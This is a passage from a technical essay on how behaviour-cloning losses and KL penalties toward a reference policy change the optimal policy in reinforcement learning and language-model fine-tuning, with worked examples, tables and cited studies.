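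Work on supervised fine-tuning suggests that the spread can be wide. *SRFT* (2025), which trains language models on demonstrations and rewards together, describes supervised training as making coarse changes across the whole policy and reinforcement learning as making finer, more selective ones. In *RL's Razor* (2025), when supervised training matched reinforcement learning on new tasks, the model lost more of its earlier abilities. With either method, the loss of ability tracked the KL divergence from the original model. But supervised training on a distribution distilled from reinforcement learning did no more damage than reinforcement learning. The side effects of a cloning loss therefore probably depend on how much the demonstrations differ from what the model already does.

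### The imitation gap

A further problem arises when the demonstrator is a teacher that sees something the student can't. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between such a teacher's policy and the policy a student learns by imitating it the imitation gap. Suppose several states s give the student the same observation o. The student must use the same probabilities in all of them, so its average cloning loss across those states is

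$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_a \pi_D(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid o)\,\Big|\,o\Big]=-\sum_a \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_D(a\mid s)\,\big|\,o\big]\log\pi(a\mid o)$$

The right-hand side is the loss for cloning a demonstrator that follows the teacher's average policy. A student that only imitates therefore learns that average, even if the teacher never behaves that way in any state.

This averaging result explains the 50 per cent success rate in Tiger Door, the maze in which a goal and a trap swap places. The teacher turns left at the last junction in half the attempts and right in the other half, and the student learns the average of the two. The result doesn't hold in general for the imitation loss that Shenfeld and colleagues use, which is an average over the student's own actions. In this maze, however, the two turns still score equally under that loss, so the success rate is the same.

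Adding the task reward to a cloning loss with a fixed weight λ helps only partly. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the trap −1, and ignore the time it takes to reach the button that reveals the goal. A student that walks straight on earns 0 on average, while one that presses the button first earns 1. Treat this as a single decision in which the teacher never presses the button. The constant c is again 1, and for λ below 1 the student's best policy is to walk straight on with probability λ. At a weight of 0.1 it skips the button in one attempt in ten, and at a weight of 1 or more it never presses it.

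An imitation gap can also slow the student down. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, the student starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The averaged policy moves left or right at random until an end comes into view. If each end is ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead, it needs 81 steps on average to see an end. A student that picked a direction and kept to it would need nine. Weihs and colleagues also trained students on a two-dimensional version, and the students whose teachers had the view closest to their own learned better policies.

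Dropping the imitation term after a first stage of training is not always enough either. Weihs and colleagues describe a student facing four doors. One hides a reward of 1 and opens only with a long code that the student must learn by trial and error. The other three open without a code. One of them hides a reward of 2 and the other two hide −2, and their order changes each time. The teacher knows where the 2 is and always opens that door. A student that imitates the teacher can't tell where the 2 is, so it opens one of the three at random and averages −0.67. To do better, it must first unlearn this habit and then happen to enter the correct code, so it is worse off than a student that never imitated. Weihs and colleagues therefore reduce the imitation loss in states where the student can't reproduce the teacher's choice.

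### Fixed weights in training runs

A fixed imitation term can speed up early learning but lower final performance. In *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, Reid (2020) trained a hunter to catch randomly moving prey on a grid, with a reward of −1 for each step before the capture. Reid first trained a teacher with Q-learning for 20,000 episodes, then trained students with an extra penalty of 10 whenever they departed from the action the teacher rated best. The students learned much faster than a plain Q-learner, but they levelled off after a couple of thousand episodes and the plain Q-learner eventually overtook them.

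Reid suggests that the teacher kept penalising small departures that might have been improvements. This is plausible because the penalties were so large that a single departure had to save more than ten steps to be worthwhile. His penalty is a fixed amount subtracted from the reward, so it doesn't produce the mixed policies that a cloning loss does, but it conflicts with the task reward in a similar way. When he penalised only the action that the teacher rated worst, students learned more slowly at first but avoided the early plateau.

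Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had more success with a fixed term. Their method, DQfD, learns Q-values and normally takes the action with the highest one. For each recorded action a_E, it adds the loss

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E)$$

where the margin ℓ is 0 for the recorded action and 0.8 for any other. The loss is zero once the recorded action leads every alternative by at least 0.8. Hester and colleagues gave it a weight of 1.0 and applied it only to the demonstrations, which they kept in the training data throughout.

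This large-margin loss distorts the Q-values but may leave the learner's choice unchanged. Suppose the records in the three-action example always show B, and the learner makes w reward-based updates to each of A and B for every supervised update. Minimising the squared errors together with the margin loss lowers A's value by 1/(2w) and raises B's by the same amount. A's value remains higher if w is greater than 5, so a learner with enough experience of its own can act optimally even with the loss at full weight. In DQfD this ratio varied because the program chose which data to replay according to the size of its prediction errors. In the hardest games it replayed demonstrations more often as training went on.

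Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, with three to twelve human demonstrations of each. It outscored the best demonstration in 14 games, so a permanent imitation term doesn't necessarily limit a learner to the demonstrator's level. Over the first million steps, it beat a similar learner without demonstrations in 41 games. Removing the supervised loss from the start of pre-training worsened results in the two games where they tried it, but this doesn't show whether removing it later would have raised the final scores.

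OpenAI's InstructGPT used a fixed cloning loss for a different purpose. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that reinforcement learning on human preferences made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. To counter this, they added the negative log-probability of text from GPT-3's original training data to the loss, with a weight of 27.8. This weight isn't comparable with those in the three-action example, because the loss and the reward have different scales and come from different data.

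The demonstrators here were the writers of the original training text. The added loss did not directly score the model's answers to customers' prompts, but relied on shared parameters to preserve abilities that the reward did not measure. It reduced the declines on every affected test, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on several, and it had little effect on how people rated the answers. Ouyang and colleagues found a weight that reversed the decline on two reading-comprehension tests while lowering the reward very little. Raising the weight on the KL penalty instead lowered the reward much more and never fully restored performance. The researchers wanted the model to keep these abilities, so the added loss was a deliberate part of the objective rather than a hint.

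Weighted sums of supervised and reward objectives remain common in language-model training, according to *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025), although *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) lists several recent methods that adjust the weights during training. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) keeps a supervised loss at a constant weight. Reducing that weight to 0.1 lowered overall accuracy from about 50 per cent, with the full method, to 44.7 per cent. The paper says the drop was moderate because the two terms have essentially the same aim, since both reward better prediction of the correct answer. Because the terms conflict so little, a constant weight is much less likely to move the model away from the best policy than it is in the three-action example.

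## The optimum under a fixed KL penalty

Like a cloning loss, a fixed KL penalty changes which policy is best, but the two lead to different best policies. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward. An action's probability under the reference policy therefore matters a great deal, and a penalty weight that looks small can still keep the learner close to the reference.

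### Tilting the reference policy

For a single decision, the learner maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big(r(a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\Big)$$

The policy that does so is

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms of the formula, which gives r(a) = β log(π\*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this expression for the reward cancels the reference probabilities, and the objective becomes

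$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The learner can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimum. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in this form, which also shows how much any other policy loses under the combined objective. Researchers call the operation that produces π\* exponential tilting.

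In the three-action example, where the reference policy picks A, B and C 5, 80 and 15 per cent of the time, the best policies are:

| Weight β | A | B | C | Expected task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 77.3% | 22.7% | under 0.1% | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 31.6% | 68.4% | under 0.1% | 0.863 |
| 1 | 6.6% | 86.2% | 7.3% | 0.755 |
| 10 | 5.2% | 80.9% | 14.0% | 0.698 |

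At any positive penalty weight, the optimal policy gives some probability to every action that the reference policy sometimes takes. The penalty therefore fails the strict test for a hint unless the reference policy takes only optimal actions. At β = 0.1, always picking A scores 0.70 under the combined objective, while the best policy scores 0.816.

A cloning loss with the same weight of 0.1 gave A 60 per cent and C 1.5 per cent. The KL penalty almost eliminates the bad action, C, but the learner still takes B, the mediocre and common action, about two-thirds of the time.

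Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the formula follows from the objective and not from a particular algorithm such as GRPO. But an algorithm may not follow the gradient of the objective as written. For a single decision, and ignoring any rescaling of rewards, the average gradient of GRPO's usual penalty is that of the forward KL, so the penalty would lead the learner to the cloning-loss optimum, with A at 60 per cent instead of 32.

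### When the better action overtakes the habitual one

Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

The reference policy favours B by 16 to 1. The two actions become equally likely when the exponential factor equals 16, which happens at

$$\beta=\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\big)}=\frac{0.2}{\ln 16}\approx 0.072$$

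Below this overtaking weight of 0.072, the learner picks A more often than B. If the designer runs the finished policy by always taking its most probable action, the policy earns 1 below that weight and 0.8 above it. The corresponding threshold for the cloning loss was about 0.13, so at a weight of 0.1 the cloned learner would pass the outcome test when run this way and the KL-penalised learner would fail it.

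When two actions earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer any more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one. They fix this by raising the rewards of rare good answers enough to cancel the difference in reference probability.

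If answers earn 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A model that starts out correct once in ten thousand attempts would reach 69 per cent, but one that starts out correct once in a million would reach only 2 per cent. A penalty weight that has little effect on one prompt can therefore largely determine the success rate on another.

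Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, change this balance by rewarding at least one success in k attempts instead of the average success rate. They prove that the optimum is still a tilted reference policy, but with a separate weight for each prompt:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

Here p\* is the success rate per attempt at the optimum. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, p\* would be about 31 per cent for the one-in-a-million prompt. For a prompt that starts at 50 per cent, p\* would be only about 72 per cent, compared with nearly 100 under the ordinary objective, because four attempts at 72 per cent already succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

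### A limit on the lost reward

Let π° be a policy that is optimal for the original problem. Since π\* maximises the combined objective and the penalty is never negative,

$$J(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\ge\;J(\pi^\circ)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$$\text{so}\qquad J(\pi^\circ)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

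The lost task reward is at most β times the divergence of an optimal policy from the reference policy. In the example, that divergence is 3.00, so at β = 0.1 the limit is 0.30. The reward actually lost is 0.137.

When several actions are optimal, the best choice of π° divides its probability among them in the same proportions as the reference policy, and the limit becomes β log(1/p), where p is the total probability that the reference policy gives to optimal actions. In a task of H steps, the divergence adds up over the steps, so if the reference policy gives each action of some optimal policy a probability of at least q, the loss is at most βH log(1/q).

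The cloning loss can reduce expected reward by at most λ(1 − π_D(A)), which never exceeds λ, however rarely the demonstrator takes the best action. The corresponding maximum for the KL penalty grows without bound as the demonstrator takes that action less often.

Reaching the penalised optimum quickly also doesn't guarantee a high task reward. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies regret, the total shortfall a learner accumulates while it learns, and notes that an algorithm with very low regret on the penalised objective might not have optimal regret on the reward alone.

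### Long responses

The probability of a long response is the product of many token probabilities, so two responses can differ enormously in probability. Researchers measure these differences in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A response that is 100 nats less likely than the usual one is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times as probable. Two responses of 1,000 tokens differ by about that much if the tokens of one are on average about 10 per cent less likely.

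Suppose the unusual response earns 1 more in reward. Its overtaking weight is then 1/100, so the best policy prefers it only when β is below 0.01. The change is abrupt. If these were the only two responses, the unusual one would have a probability of about 0.01 per cent at β = 0.011 and more than 99.99 per cent at β = 0.009.

With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the optimal policy would choose the better response about once in 10³⁹ tries. With a cloning loss of the same weight, it would choose that response about 90 per cent of the time, because the limit that Huang and colleagues derive for the probability of all other responses stays finite however rare the best one is. These figures describe only the optimal policies; with either term, a learner that starts from the reference policy would have almost no chance of ever sampling the better response.

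Comparing single responses can exaggerate the problem, because there may be many ways to write a good answer. When a group of responses have equal rewards, the formula uses their total reference probability. If e⁶⁰ good responses were each 100 nats less likely than the usual one, the group as a whole would be 40 nats less likely and would overtake it at β = 0.025.

Whether a weight is small therefore depends on the differences in reward and in the reference policy's log-probabilities. *AGPO* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, compared weights of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. Single-attempt accuracy was highest without the penalty on all five test sets, but a weight of 0.001 lowered it by only 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points. With a reward difference of 1, that weight would hold back the higher-reward response only if the reference policy made it more than 1,000 nats less likely than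 the alternative, so the modest effect is unsurprising. This comparison is rough because algorithms of this kind often rescale rewards. In *KVPO* (2026), a method for training a video generator, weights of 3 to 5 worked best and training without a penalty collapsed.

### Actions with zero reference probability

If π_ref(a) is zero, the formula assigns zero probability to action a at every positive β. A learner that takes the action with any positive probability incurs an infinite penalty, which no finite reward can offset.

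In the version of the example where the demonstrator never picks A, the best policy under a cloning loss at λ = 0.1 still picks A 58 per cent of the time. Under a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the best policy never picks A and picks B more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Its expected reward is just under the reference-optimal value of 0.8, which is the highest expected reward a policy can achieve using only actions that have nonzero probability under the reference policy.

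*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, though the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. Exact zeros arise when a program samples only from the most likely tokens and treats the truncated distribution as the reference, or when a rule blocks certain actions.

### Several decisions in a row

In a task with several steps, the same formula applies in each state, with a soft value in place of the reward. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the equations. The soft value V\*(s) of a state satisfies

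$$e^{V^*(s)/\beta}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}\big]$$

where Q\* is the immediate reward plus the expected soft value of the next state. Soft values already include the penalties that the learner will incur later.

In the earlier example, the learner can go left for a reward of 0.85 or right to the three-action decision. Suppose the reference policy goes each way half the time, and β is 0.1. Going right could earn 1, but the soft value of the three-action decision is 0.816, so the best policy goes right 41 per cent of the time. If a designer used the unpenalised value of 1 in the formula, the learner would go right 82 per cent of the time. Zhang warns against this substitution because it omits the later penalties.

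For a language model that only writes text, choosing tokens by their soft values produces the same policy as tilting the probabilities of whole responses. The two can differ when chance affects the outcome, for example when the model uses a tool with unpredictable results. Tilting the probabilities of whole attempts would then make lucky tool results more likely, which no policy can do.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

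Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then renormalises. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that the tilting formula does the same. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior. To make the likelihood a valid probability, they shift the rewards so that none is positive, which does not affect the optimum.

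In the three-action example at β = 0.1, subtracting 1 from every reward gives likelihoods of 1 for A, 0.135 for B and 0.00005 for C. The prior odds are 16 to 1 in favour of B and the likelihood ratio is 7.4 to 1 in favour of A, so the posterior odds are about 2.2 to 1 in favour of B. Halving β squares the likelihoods, as if the learner had observed the same evidence twice.

Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Reinforcement learning is one method. Another, which needs no training, is to sample from the reference policy and keep each action with a probability equal to its likelihood. In the example, this would keep about one sample in six, and the kept samples would be 32 per cent A and 68 per cent B. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which covers imitating reinforcement learning for models whose parameters are inaccessible, restates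 the equivalence for whole sequences of actions and any positive β.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to defend the penalty. Maximising reward alone leads a language model to produce only the highest-scoring sequences, even if it explores perfectly and the reward captures human preferences exactly. They consider this a flaw in the objective, since users also want the fluency and variety of the original model. On this view the penalty is part of the objective rather than a hint, because the prior helps describe the desired behaviour.

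That defence depends on what the designer wants from the reference policy. A model trained on a large body of human writing contains information about good text that a reward may miss. But in the three-action example, the designer already knows that A is best, and the demonstrator's preference for B isn't evidence against this. Calling the result a posterior doesn't make it a better solution to the original problem. Bayes' rule also doesn't determine β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on settings like this.

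Training may also stop far from the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the equivalence but says that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from the reference. A neural network may also be unable to represent the posterior exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that when β is small, this limitation can push a model toward repeating a single valid answer, which is easy to represent.

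### References that are overconfident away from the data

The formula assumes that the reference policy's probabilities are meaningful in every state the learner visits. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail in robot control, where policies often sample continuous actions from a normal distribution whose mean and variance come from a neural network. When the researchers fitted such a network to demonstrations, the predicted variance was small near the demonstrated states and almost zero elsewhere, so the reference policy was most confident where it had no data.

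If the learner's mean action differs from the reference mean by d, the KL penalty includes the term d²/(2σ²), where σ² is the reference variance. When d is 0.5, this term is 12.5 at a variance of 0.01 and 125 at a variance of 0.001. The gradient grows in proportion to 1/σ², so training can become unstable.

The optimum also depends on the variance of the reference policy. If that policy is normal with variance σ², and the reward rises by g for each unit of the action, the optimal policy's mean is shifted from the reference mean by gσ²/β. Cutting the variance to a tenth therefore has the same effect on the mean as multiplying β by ten. If the variance is smallest in unfamiliar states, a fixed β keeps the policy's mean closest to the reference where the reference is least reliable.

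To test the effect of the variance alone, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy whose mean actions achieved 60 per cent of optimal performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and the learner's returns fell or training became unstable. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

Their remedy was a Gaussian process, a model that predicts an action by comparing the current state with the recorded ones. Its predictions become less certain as the state moves away from them. They tested it on a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success. The learner reached a stable success rate of 90 per cent within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the previous leading method, needed four times as many.

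A further experiment on the door task shows that the gain depended on the reference policy's variances, not only on its mean predictions. Every reference policy had the same means, which succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on their own. With the Gaussian process's variances, the learner reached nearly 100 per cent. With variances from neural-network methods designed to measure uncertainty, it reached at most 20 per cent and later deteriorated, so the penalty left it well below the policy it was meant to learn from. Keeping the variance above about 0.01 did not solve the problem.

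The Gaussian process requires more computation as the number of recorded steps grows. In a simulated running task with 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. But in that task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as all 15 demonstrations, and a round with just one took 16 seconds.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

A recent method for language models turns the model itself into the teacher by showing it a correct answer. The student writes its own answers without seeing the demonstration, and training pulls its token probabilities toward those of the teacher. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derived the optimum when the loss also includes a KL penalty toward the original model π₀:

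$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,y')}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

Here x is the question, y is an answer and y′ is a correct demonstration. The policy is again a tilted reference policy, but the tilt depends on how much more likely the model is to write y after seeing y′. The task reward affects the policy only through the selection of correct demonstrations. Lowering β to zero doesn't restore the original problem, because the pull toward the teacher remains.

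The method also treats equally correct answers differently. Suppose the original model writes one correct answer four times as often as another. Under the usual KL-penalised objective, the ratio stays at four. If the demonstrations raise the common answer's log-probability by 2 on average and the rare one's by 1, self-distillation with β = 0 increases the ratio to about 11. Such an increase is likely when most demonstrations resemble the common answer.

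Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on four sets of science questions. They measured accuracy on one attempt (pass@1) and the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts (pass@16). For Qwen3-8B, self-distillation with one demonstration raised pass@1 from 71.9 to 72.7 per cent but lowered pass@16 from 83.6 to 78.7 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, pass@1 rose from 62.0 to 69.1 per cent and pass@16 fell from 84.0 to 75.5 per cent.

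They also trained models to find paths through graphs that had several valid routes, some easier than others. Self-distilled models did well on familiar graphs but failed when the test graphs had fewer valid routes. Giving the teacher more varied demonstrations from other models didn't help. The derivation assumes a fixed teacher, but the teacher in these experiments was a moving average of the student, so some of the lost variety may come from the student's tendencies feeding back into its teacher.

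## What remains as the weight goes to zero

Both imitation terms usually change which policy is best at any positive weight, so a designer who wants the original problem's solution has to rely on the limit as the weight goes to zero. Suppose for now that a program finds the exact optimum at every weight. In a single decision, the task reward then always approaches its maximum as the weight on a cloning loss vanishes, but with a KL penalty this happens only if the reference policy gives some probability to an optimal action. When several policies earn the same highest reward, the reference still determines which one the program reaches.

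### Ties between optimal policies

The original problem doesn't rank optimal policies against each other, but the penalised problem does at every positive weight. Let π_β be the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, and let π° be any policy that is optimal for the original problem. Since π_β scores at least as well as π° under the combined objective,

$$0\;\le\;J(\pi^\circ)-J(\pi_\beta)\;\le\;\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

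The bracket can't be negative, so π_β is at least as close to the reference as every optimal policy. The lost reward falls to zero as β does, so the limit is an optimal policy, and no other optimal policy is closer to the reference. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is exactly one such limit if the problem has finitely many states and actions and at least one optimal policy has a finite divergence from the reference.

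*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with five possible answers. The first three are correct and earn a reward of 1. The table shows each answer's probability under the reference policy and under the best policy as β falls.

| Answer | 1 (correct) | 2 (correct) | 3 (correct) | 4 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
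| β = 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

The reference policy is correct half the time, so removing the wrong answers doubles the probability of each correct one. This gives the filtered model, which is the reference policy restricted to answers that earn full reward, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A cloning loss has the same limit here as its weight goes to zero if the demonstrator has the reference policy's probabilities, because actions with equal rewards share the same denominator in the formula for its optimum. If the demonstrator never takes an optimal action, however, the cloning loss does not favour any optimal action over another.

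Setting β directly to zero gives no such choice. The filtered model's divergence from the reference is log 2, or 0.69, while that of a policy that always gives answer 1 is log 10, or 2.30. Under the combined objective they score 1 − 0.69β and 1 − 2.30β, so the filtered model scores higher by 1.61β. This gap shrinks with β but stays positive for any β above zero. At β = 0 both policies score 1, as does any other policy that gives only the three correct answers.

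The policy that training finds at β = 0 then depends on the algorithm. One example is the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change instead of its parameters. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) studies an idealised version that starts from the reference policy and takes infinitely small steps with no penalty. It proves that the policy at time t is exactly the optimal one for a penalty of weight 1/t, so the method converges to the same closest optimal policy as a vanishing penalty.

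The ordinary policy gradient does not. Suppose the learner in the five-answer example stores one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Each step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the most common correct answer's score rises fastest. When the learner reaches 99.4 per cent accuracy, it gives answer 2 with probability 83 per cent, and this probability approaches 100 per cent with further training. With a KL penalty of weight 0.2, the learner reaches almost the same accuracy but gives answer 2 with probability 44 per cent.

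### Ties in tasks with several steps

When a task has several steps, the limit can favour one optimal action over another even if the reference policy takes them equally often. Suppose the learner first goes left or right and then chooses between two actions. After going left, both actions earn 1. After going right, one earns 1 and the other 0. The reference policy picks each action half the time at every choice. Left and right are both optimal first actions, because the learner can earn 1 either way.

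Three of the four equally likely attempts under the reference policy succeed, and the probability of each approaches one third as β goes to zero. Two of those three start by going left, so in the limit the learner goes left two-thirds of the time. The soft values, which include later penalties, are 1 for going left and about 1 − β log 2 for going right. Their difference goes to zero with β, but the tilting formula divides it by β, so a two-to-one preference for going left remains.

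The preference can grow much stronger in longer tasks. For example, one route may leave both of two actions optimal at every later step, while another leaves only one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second route accumulates about 6.2 nats more divergence from a uniform reference, which produces a preference of about 500 to 1 for the first. Jhaveri and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated task with three states, two actions and a uniform reference. As the weight fell, the learned policy in one state settled on a single action even though both were optimal.

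They also propose keeping the state-by-state choice by estimating soft values with a much smaller weight than the one used to turn those values into action probabilities. If the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger one goes to zero, the policy converges in each state to the reference restricted to that state's optimal actions. In the left-or-right example, a learner that acts with a weight of 0.1 but uses values calculated with a weight of 0.01 goes left only 52 per cent of the time. The resulting policy is optimal in the limit, though not for either penalised problem.

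These differences don't affect expected task reward, so a designer who cares only about that can ignore them. However, optimal policies can differ in risk. In another of Jhaveri and colleagues' tasks, one action gives a guaranteed return of 2 and the other gives an equal chance of 4 or 0. Both are optimal, but a designer might have good reason to prefer one.

### Optimal actions missing from the reference

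As the weight goes to zero, the limit of the KL-penalised optimum is only guaranteed to be reference-optimal, meaning the best possible without actions that the reference policy never takes. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that soft values rise steadily toward the reference-optimal values as the weight falls, but these may be lower than the true optimal values.

The counterexample has one state, and an action is any number from 0 to 1. The reference policy picks a number uniformly at random. The action 0.5 earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0. A policy that always picks 0.5 is optimal without the penalty, but the reference gives any single number a probability of zero, so that policy's divergence from the reference is infinite. Any policy with a finite divergence picks 0.5 with probability zero and has an expected reward of 0. The best expected reward under the penalty is therefore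 0 at every positive β and remains 0 as β goes to zero, although always picking 0.5 would earn 1.

The example depends on a reward with a single isolated spike. If the reward changed smoothly around one half, nearby numbers would earn nearly as much, and the limit would recover the full reward. When there are finitely many actions and the reference gives each a nonzero probability, reference-optimal and optimal mean the same thing. They can differ when the reference gives some actions zero probability.

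This gap appears with finitely many actions in the version of the three-action example where the reference policy never picks A. As β goes to zero, the best policy under a KL penalty approaches picking B every time and earning the reference-optimal 0.8. Under a cloning loss toward a demonstrator with the same probabilities, the best policy earns 1 − λ for small λ. Its probability of picking A rises from 58 per cent at λ = 0.1 to 96 per cent at λ = 0.01 and 100 per cent in the limit. In this example, therefore, the cloning loss passes the limit test for a hint and the KL penalty fails it.

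With the KL penalty, the best policy changes abruptly at zero. It picks B at β = 0.000001 and A at β = 0. A schedule that ends at exactly zero restores the original objective for its final stage. But a learner that has solved every earlier problem exactly starts that stage with no probability on A, so it never samples A and gets no signal that A is better.

In this idealised setting, a very small reference probability is quite different from zero. If the reference picks A once in a million attempts and B 80 per cent of the time, the best policy prefers A to B once β is below 0.015. At a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the threshold is still 0.0022. The threshold depends on the probability only through its logarithm, so a low enough weight recovers even an extremely rare action. This analysis assumes exact solutions, so it ignores the difficulty of finding such an action.

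Cloning losses can also change earlier decisions. In the example, the learner goes left for 0.85 to avoid a later conflict with the demonstrator. This distortion disappears before the weight λ reaches zero. With the original demonstrator, who picks A 5 per cent of the time, the best policy goes right once λ is below about 0.076.

### How quickly the lost reward shrinks

When the reference includes the best action, the effect of a KL penalty fades much sooner than that of a cloning loss as their weights shrink equally towards zero. The table uses the original three-action example, in which the demonstrator and the reference each pick A 5 per cent of the time.

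| Weight | Reward lost with KL penalty | Reward lost with cloning loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 0.02 | 0.00015 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.000000007 | 0.0095 |

Under the cloning loss, B has a probability of about 4λ, so halving the weight roughly halves the lost reward. Under the KL penalty, B is 16e^(−0.2/β) times as likely as A, and halving β squares the exponential factor. The general bound derived earlier, β times the divergence of an optimal policy from the reference, allows a loss of 0.03 at β = 0.01, but the actual loss is several million times smaller.

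Müller and Cayci prove that this is typical of discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, when the reference gives every action some probability. The lost reward shrinks roughly as e^(−Δ/β), where Δ is a positive number that depends on the problem. They also prove a lower bound of nearly the same size. In the three-action example, Δ is the reward gap of 0.2 between A and B.

The exponential rate helps only once β is small compared with Δ, and β must be smaller still when the reference strongly favours an inferior action. A designer who stops annealing at a small positive weight may therefore lose almost nothing or almost everything, depending on quantities that are usually unknown.

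### Schedules in exact dynamic programming

So far the program has solved each penalised problem completely before lowering the weight, but real algorithms lower it while they are still improving the policy. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (Smirnova and Dohmatob, 2019) analyses this for dynamic programming, in which a program that knows the rules of the environment repeatedly updates its estimate of each state's value from its estimates for the states that can follow. Without a penalty, each pass multiplies the error in these estimates by at most the discount factor γ, so at γ = 0.9 the error falls by at least a tenth.

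An added penalty distorts every pass. Let b_t be the largest size that the weighted penalty can have at pass t, for any policy in any state. For the simplest version of the algorithm, Smirnova and Dohmatob's bound on the largest error in any state after N passes is

$$\|V_N-V^*\|\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(2\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,N-t}\,b_t\;+\;\gamma^{N}\,\|V_0-V^*\|\Big)$$

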